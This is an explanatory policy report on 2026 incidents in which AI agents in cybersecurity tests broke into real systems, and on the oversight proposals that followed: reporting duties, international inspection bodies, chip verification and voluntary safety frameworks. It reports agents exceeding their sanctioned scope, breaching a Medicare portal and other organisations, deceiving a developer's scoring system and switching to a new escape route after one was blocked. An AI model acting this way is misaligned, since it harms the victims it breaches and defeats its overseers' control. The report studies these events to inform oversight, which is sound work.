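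The investigators worked within limits that OpenAI set. Greenblatt writes that the company defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. The version that Redwood Research published lists dates from 26 June. The warnings in May fall outside both periods. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter suggested that a law should require this access for sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not volunteer it.

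### The Medicare portal

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get some data from one government body. It then broke into an old statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but the statistics were aggregates with no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

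OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach (84 counting from the US date, 18 June). It took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

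The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident's impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out this timeline from documents the government released in November.

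The documents also show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Public bodies can be embarrassed by an incident too, so telling a government does not guarantee that the public will find out.

### Anthropic, Google and the British institute

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber tests. It started on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026)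 reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had therefore held evidence of the first breach for about three months, and needed about a day to find it once it looked. Spot checks might well have missed it. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*. An inspector sampling runs at random would have had to read about 15,000 for an even chance of finding at least one of the six, so requiring an automated search of every run would work better.

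The Google case is much less well documented. In May, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief account on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Google confirmed the incident in September, after press reports. It is unclear when the company found out.

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar failure in July, when agents in one of its own cyber tests took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute reported the failure within about eight days, much faster than the companies reported the April and June breaches. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because the institute had far fewer runs to check, but it shows that a tester can find and report its own mistakes within days.

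### Whether anyone had a duty to report

Australian law let developers decide whether to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to the Australian parliament and said they would welcome a reporting law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The United States probably had no general federal duty to report either.

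California's SB 53 was in force, but it covers only a few kinds of incident. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify because the agents tried to fool OpenAI's scoring system. It would do so only if their deception got around the company's controls or monitoring and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably would not qualify, because it caused no death or injury and the agent apparently did not deceive OpenAI.

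The EU had the clearest duty, and the European Commission has said that OpenAI broke it over an earlier escape in May.

A stricter reporting deadline would have removed only a small part of the delay, because most of it came before the developers knew about the breaches. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. For the earliest of Anthropic's breaches, the same rule would have saved a few days out of about three months. Requiring developers to search their test records promptly would therefore have helped more than a reporting deadline.

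### What a public body could have detected

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion into its own portal, even though a government can watch its own networks. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Both the victim and the developer may have missed other intrusions, so the list of known cases is probably incomplete.

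Even a victim that notices an attack may not be able to trace it. Hugging Face detected the agents within days but needed OpenAI's records to learn where they had come from. A public monitor would have needed the same records, and no outside body is known to have had standing access to them in July.

Searching those records is also expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Over a year that would exceed $180 million, well above the British institute's annual funding of £66 million. A public body could more realistically order developers to search their own records and then check how well they did, for example by planting test cases for the search to find.

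Such a body could also have acted sooner, by telling every developer to check its records on the day the first case came to light. Anthropic checked its records because it happened to read a competitor's announcement.

### What the inquiries have produced

Australia has gone furthest. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another concerns legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses, since a company may keep quiet if its report could be used against it. The review also suggests exploring a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

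Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Australia's AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, and companies that refused these assessments could be penalised, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia would then have legal powers that Britain lacks, but would have the same difficulty enforcing them against a company that trains and tests its models abroad.

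None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Outsiders cannot judge whether the proposals address what went wrong because the government has not published the review's findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

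The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken early steps before the Hugging Face attack became public, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their security incidents and safeguards, and some of their marketing material (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September.

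The FTC can demand documents without a new AI law, whereas METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it. But the FTC's job is to protect consumers, and the victims here were mostly companies and government agencies. Its strongest case might be that a developer misled customers about how well its safeguards worked. Such a case would not establish whether an unreleased model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

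The FTC also plans to seek testimony from METR's researchers, according to The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*. Developers may be slower to invite outside investigators if those investigators can become witnesses against them. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on invitations.

### Engineering failures or a case for outside monitoring

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that the incidents were engineering failures that ordinary security rules would fix. Much of the evidence fits this view. Anthropic's test environments were misconfigured, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. OpenAI also ran its cyber tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, which it believes would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

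OpenAI's later record also supports LeCun. After it began monitoring tests in real time, it told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae. The earlier delay was 83 days, and OpenAI shortened it before Australia had passed any new law. Both companies also paused some riskier work while they made changes.

But OpenAI itself concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, meaning that the agents' own behaviour was part of the problem, along with the weak barriers around them. OpenAI blocked one way out on 5 and 6 July, and the agents were using another by 8 July. A company that only closes gaps after its models find them may fall behind as the models get better at finding them.

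METR therefore wants independent investigators to look for root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents had deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts first. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, gave her personal view that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

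Even if LeCun is right about the causes, someone outside OpenAI still has to check that the company follows the rules. Its monitoring tools worked in June, but its staff did not act on what the tools detected. A security inspector could have asked who had the authority to stop a test and whether alerts reached that person. This would require access to the company's procedures and logs, but not much expertise in AI. Working out why the agents behaved as they did requires much more, including access to the model, its training history and records of its reasoning. Governments could introduce security inspections fairly soon, but investigating a model in this way would probably require a new law and more specialists than most governments employ.

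## Proposals for an international body with powers to verify

Researchers have designed international bodies that could send inspectors into data centres, and in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries urged UN members to explore creating one. The UN's AI bodies do not have this power, and the incident channel between the US and China does not give either government the right to send inspectors.

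Three proposals cover most of the range of powers suggested for such a body. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would check governments, which would still inspect their own developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that could also inspect companies and data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, proposing a treaty under which American and Chinese inspectors would approve medium-sized training runs and governments would ban larger ones.

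| | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Inspectorate (Belfield) | Treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects whom | The organisation audits governments, which inspect developers | The agency monitors companies and data centres | American and Chinese inspectors and the treaty's technical staff check data centres and training runs |
| What they measure | Whether a state has adopted the standards and can enforce them | Compliance with agreed safeguards, such as risk assessments | Where AI chips are, what they do, and the FLOP in each training run |
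| What a breach triggers | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Loss of advanced chip imports | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and "protective actions" |
| Main precedents | Aviation, shipping and rules against money laundering | The International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Cold War arms control and the Chemical Weapons Convention |

### Certifying governments, as in aviation

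The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that audits how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the results. It cannot ground aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related rules, so a country that neglects air safety can lose access to some of the world's largest markets. The International Maritime Organization audits countries in a similar way, and ports can turn away or detain ships from those that fail.

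Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify a country if its laws met international standards and its regulator could enforce them. The test of enforcement resembles one used by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and publicly lists those with weak controls.

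The standards could require each country to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would have to describe a planned model to its national regulator before training it, so the rules could cover models meant only for internal use.

If a country lost its certificate, other members would refuse products made with its AI and stop selling it specialised chips. Because governments often prefer to leave the cost of punishing a violator to others, Trager and colleagues suggest that each member should have to write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. The bans would then take effect unless governments acted to stop them. In the game between two governments, the bans would provide the outside penalty that a country cannot impose on itself.

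The penalty would work best against small countries. A ban on American or Chinese AI would hurt the countries that imposed it, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could unravel the system. Customs officers would also find software harder to stop than aircraft, and they could not tell by looking at a drug or a machine part whether an uncertified model had helped design it. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

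A more immediate problem is that certification requires states to have national regulators. Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to develop licensing or something close to it within years. Three years later, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, had no federal licensing of frontier models and would fail a strict audit.

### An inspectorate with a bargain over chips

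The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear material, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 strengthened those safeguards by restricting exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that do not accept them.

Belfield would copy both halves of this arrangement. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the checks. The agency would start with simple work, such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised. It would then monitor chips remotely and eventually visit the largest data centres. It would also help countries gain skills, computing power and access to AI, which might reassure governments that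 suspect "safety" is a way to shut them out.

Chips are a good source of leverage because they are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cut off from them soon falls behind. The supply is also concentrated. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each controlled nuclear good, while one to three companies control many of the steps in making an AI chip. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The restrictions would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so most of the electronics trade could continue as before.

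The same leverage has little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It would work better on countries that import them, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could align allied rules, but it could not assure Washington or Beijing that the other country's developers had paused.

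Belfield replies that American export controls already deny China the best chips, whereas the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. The controls also already give countries a reason to smuggle chips, build their own or find training methods that need fewer, and the agreement would add to this problem.

Critics of the comparison with the IAEA argue that the great powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and do not agree about AI. Belfield hoped that testing by government institutes would supply the evidence needed for agreement. The institutes have since produced a good deal of evidence, but that alone has not persuaded the American government, which still opposes global governance of AI.

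Another criticism is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or seal like uranium. Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres. This is a good reply for models that have not been trained yet, but not for finished ones, which need far fewer chips to run.

### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not think the NPT's record is good enough for AI. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. They believe that superintelligent AI built with current methods could cause human extinction, so even one failure would be unacceptable. They want to stop development until researchers know how to control such systems, which they say could take decades. Readers who think the danger is small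 will see less reason to support a halt.

The treaty sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government reports the run in advance, including the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical staff can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.
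- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. People could go on using those models.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in the three US state laws. Some existing models already exceed it, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for error, since computation is only a proxy for what a model can do.

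The treaty would also give governments 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into sites they had declared to the technical body. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership, if they accepted monitoring.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the system. If it found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, require a country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" to stop dangerous development. But the council would decide by consensus, including on whether to approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, such an inspection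 goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

The treaty partly makes up for this through intelligence gathering. Each country would monitor compliance with its own satellites and spies, and would promise not to obstruct the other's. A government that vetoed an inspection would arouse suspicion, and its rival could respond by restarting its own AI development. The same threat sustains the agreement in Gan's model, but only if the rival finds out in time.

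### Finding the chips and checking their use

Proposals for verification usually start with chips. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry, and auditors could check entries at random. If 1% of the registered chips had disappeared, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

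Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 5,000 kilometres further from the auditor than its owner claims would take at least 50 milliseconds longer.

Most AI chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status would complicate any treaty. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent for handling this problem. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

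A registry covers only the chips entered in it. Companies sold large numbers of chips before any registry existed, and China is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues propose that governments search for existing chips through sales records, power use and interviews with technicians. They expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and think sites with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

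Clusters of those sizes could still be used to break the treaty. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 would take about four months.

Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers and look for tampering. Arms control offers plenty of experience with on-site inspections, including hundreds in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty. Routine visits miss undeclared sites, so Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

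A government would struggle to empty a large data centre in a day without anyone noticing, especially if inspectors could search vehicles as they left. It could easily delete a model in that time, though, and inspectors cannot tell from a wiped computer what it had been used for. They might prove that a country had hidden a cluster without learning what it had trained there. The treaty addresses this by making the hidden cluster itself a violation.

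At declared sites, the harder task is to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore require connections between chips to be too slow for training a large model but fast enough for answering users' questions. They could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or have operators declare what their chips did, then rerun some of the work to check that the results match. Cameras and seals would help, as they do for the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

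Hardware built into chips could eventually report how the chips are used without constant visits by inspectors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that hardware able to withstand secret tampering by a government was still two to five years away.

These checks would be less useful against a dangerous model that already exists. Inspectors can detect a large training run more easily than they can tell whether a trained model is doing AI research or answering harmless questions. Scher and colleagues did not think the models that existed in August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence, but they warn that monitoring will get harder as models improve. The treaty also allows lighter checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites, which would be obvious places to cheat.

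None of these checks measures what a model can do, so an international body that monitored capability thresholds would also have to test models. It would face the same difficulties that national institutes already do.

### How limits on computation wear out

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, at the low end of Barnett's range. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold in the three US state laws, and shows how much computation an equally capable model would need in later years.

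| Years later | Improving 3 times a year | Improving 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

At the slower rate, the model would still be just above the treaty's ban threshold after four years. At the faster rate, it would be far below the threshold but still large enough to need inspectors' approval. But a developer could avoid the inspectors by training it for about eight weeks on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored.

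Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits regularly. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would also have to shrink. At the threefold rate, the limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumers' own computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

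They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would enforce the ban through intelligence work, whistleblower protection and the interviews with researchers that Barnett proposed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of. But they acknowledge that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

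Belfield, by contrast, expects computation thresholds to rise over time so that they keep covering only the few largest models. That suits a regulator who wants to examine each new generation at the frontier. But a model that can help beginners make a pathogen remains dangerous when smaller companies can afford to train one like it, so a threshold meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability has to fall.

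### What political leaders and companies have proposed

The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September. Other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

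*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three requests. Companies should test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

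The leaders chose capabilities as the trigger, whereas the three research designs rely heavily on computation. A capability trigger is closer to what governments worry about, but it requires tests that everyone trusts.

The call leaves most of the design to later negotiations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call does not create an agency, specify the thresholds or establish mandatory testing. Governments would also have to settle who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, and what states can do once they have met. If states could only talk, the new body would have less power than the European Commission already has.

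The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, so most frontier developers were outside the signatories' jurisdiction. The signatories could still make testing a condition of selling in their own markets and recognise one another's checks, which would be a limited form of certification.

António Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He later called in Bridgetown for talks on a multilateral framework, but did not say whether it would include inspections.

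By July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the US government's role. A US-led body could reach most frontier developers quickly, but China would have little reason to admit its inspectors without gaining similar rights in return.

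Amodei later suggested giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. An international inspector with that access could see internal deployment, which the pre-release tests proposed in the leaders' call would miss, but only for as long as the company chose to grant the access.

Campaigners outside government have asked for firmer limits. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, called for an agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. In October 2026, scientists again called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. By early December, governments had announced no binding agreement on either the limits or the body.

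### Objections to international inspection

Sceptics doubt that great powers would give up a technology as valuable as advanced AI, and history offers no clear example. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and to START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to retire more than 4,000 warheads each. States have also banned blinding laser weapons.

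None of these precedents is a close match. The naval powers kept large fleets, START I still allowed each side 6,000 warheads, and blinding lasers never had much economic potential. Scher and colleagues accept that the precedents show governments can agree to such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. They also judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The objection is weaker against certification, under which governments would accept outside audits of their regulation, as they already do in aviation and shipping.

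Inspections could also leak secrets. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that countries used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and would reduce this risk by leaving company inspections to national regulators. Belfield suggests remote checks that reveal whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues would expose much more information. Its technical body would share everything it learned with both the US and Chinese governments, which could include details of how developers in each country train their models. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they had seen. The leaks would do limited damage while the treaty held, because nobody could lawfully use the secrets to train a larger model. If the treaty collapsed, each country would resume competing with more knowledge of the other's methods.

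The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China. Other countries would have to follow its rules but would have no vote on the council unless those two governments admitted them. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, but this is a reason for public control, not for limiting the council to two governments.

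The council could include more countries, which would make it more legitimate but could make it slower. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues discuss weighted votes and permanent seats as ways to keep powerful states involved.

The time needed to set up such a body is a serious problem. The IAEA began work in 1957 but didn't adopt its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield expects that building similar institutions for AI could take years or decades, and that limits on computation might be of little use by then. Trager and colleagues are more optimistic, and think governments could agree on the structure of a certification body within six months of a summit, and that a small group could start first.

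National governments can also act faster than the international body. In 2015, after an airliner from Sharm el-Sheikh airport crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport on its own authority. With the necessary laws, governments could restrict a dangerous model in the same way while an international audit continued.

Hausenloy and Dennis thought the UN should concentrate on norms because it lacked the technical capacity to oversee advanced models. That is a good reason not to put a UN agency in charge of testing models soon, but a weaker reason to keep the UN out of auditing governments, which two of its agencies, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, already do. Few governments have the legal powers and staff to inspect their own AI developers, and a UN body for AI could start by checking each government for these.

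## Voluntary commitments in the meantime: the Seoul pledges and Anthropic's policy

An international inspectorate could take years to build, and most governments still have no power to hold back a frontier model, but developers can already hold back their own. Some supporters of public monitoring have therefore asked developers to make promises first, with laws to follow. Developers have been making such promises since 2023, so there is now a record to judge them by.

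### The case for promising first

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, made the original case for such policies. "Responsible scaling policy" is an early name for a safety framework, in which a developer states what level of capability its present protections can handle and at what point it would stop deploying or improving its models until the protections catch up.

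METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols, its developer would need to reliably stop every user from getting that help and secure the weights against theft. A developer that could not stop users from getting that help would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. A developer with weak security would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

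A company can adopt a policy like this without waiting for a legislature and revise it as it learns. METR hoped that several developers would adopt such policies within months, and that outsiders would then compare and criticise them. Regulators could later use the tests that had worked and hire the people who had run them.

METR also thought the idea would appeal to people who disagree about the danger. The developer promises to stop if tests reveal a dangerous ability and to carry on if they don't. People who fear a catastrophe and people who think that fear is overblown can both support this policy, because each group expects the tests to prove it right. But this works only if the tests give a clear answer, and METR added a condition in brackets: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

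METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". It reworded that passage a month after publication because readers worried that people would take it to mean the opposite.

METR also saw that the policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones did not, so it proposed an escape clause. A developer that had tried all the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation, could in some cases continue past its own limits because its rivals' models were too dangerous for it to hold back. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

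### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since, according to METR. The signatories include the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Few other arrangements on frontier AI cover both American and Chinese developers.

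Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would check whether a model had reached them. A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds promised not to develop or deploy the model. Each company would set its own thresholds, but agreed to take advice on them from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate".

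Governments made a looser promise. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together to identify thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, which ended without common thresholds.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

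METR also found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) set both, and so had written down both halves of the strongest Seoul promise. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development. All twelve frameworks let the company revise the text, and Anthropic has since rewritten the version that METR counted.

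### Whether companies do what they promised

METR's comparison covers what the frameworks contain. It is harder to find out whether companies follow them, because much of the relevant conduct happens in private.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that leading companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023. They broke the commitments down into a detailed scoring scheme and searched for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

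A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them exposed, so those zeros do not prove that the weights were unprotected. The study is better evidence about openness than about safety. But the two are hard to separate when nobody can enforce a promise, because outsiders who cannot see whether a company has kept its word have little reason to rely on it.

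Companies sometimes report their own lapses. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and had run one set that was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

The new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic's reasons were sensible, since rushing tests makes them worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin. But Anthropic itself had found the breach, judged how serious it was and relaxed the rule.

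Anthropic now commissions an outside review roughly once a year. It covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that this meant Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

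The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet its standard for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it switched on the full set of protections for the first time. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from many users getting around the filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect this danger.

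In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in the announcement.

One problem was the "zone of ambiguity", in which Anthropic's models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but could not persuade others to act on uncertain evidence. METR's bargain between the worried and the unworried depended on tests that could show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic found that the tests did not settle this.

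Politics was another. The company wrote that governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place on its own. The research organisation RAND describes a security level, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

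The policy also makes a collective-action argument. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others race on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its promise before it faced the problem, whereas METR's escape clause was meant for a developer that already faced one.

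The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

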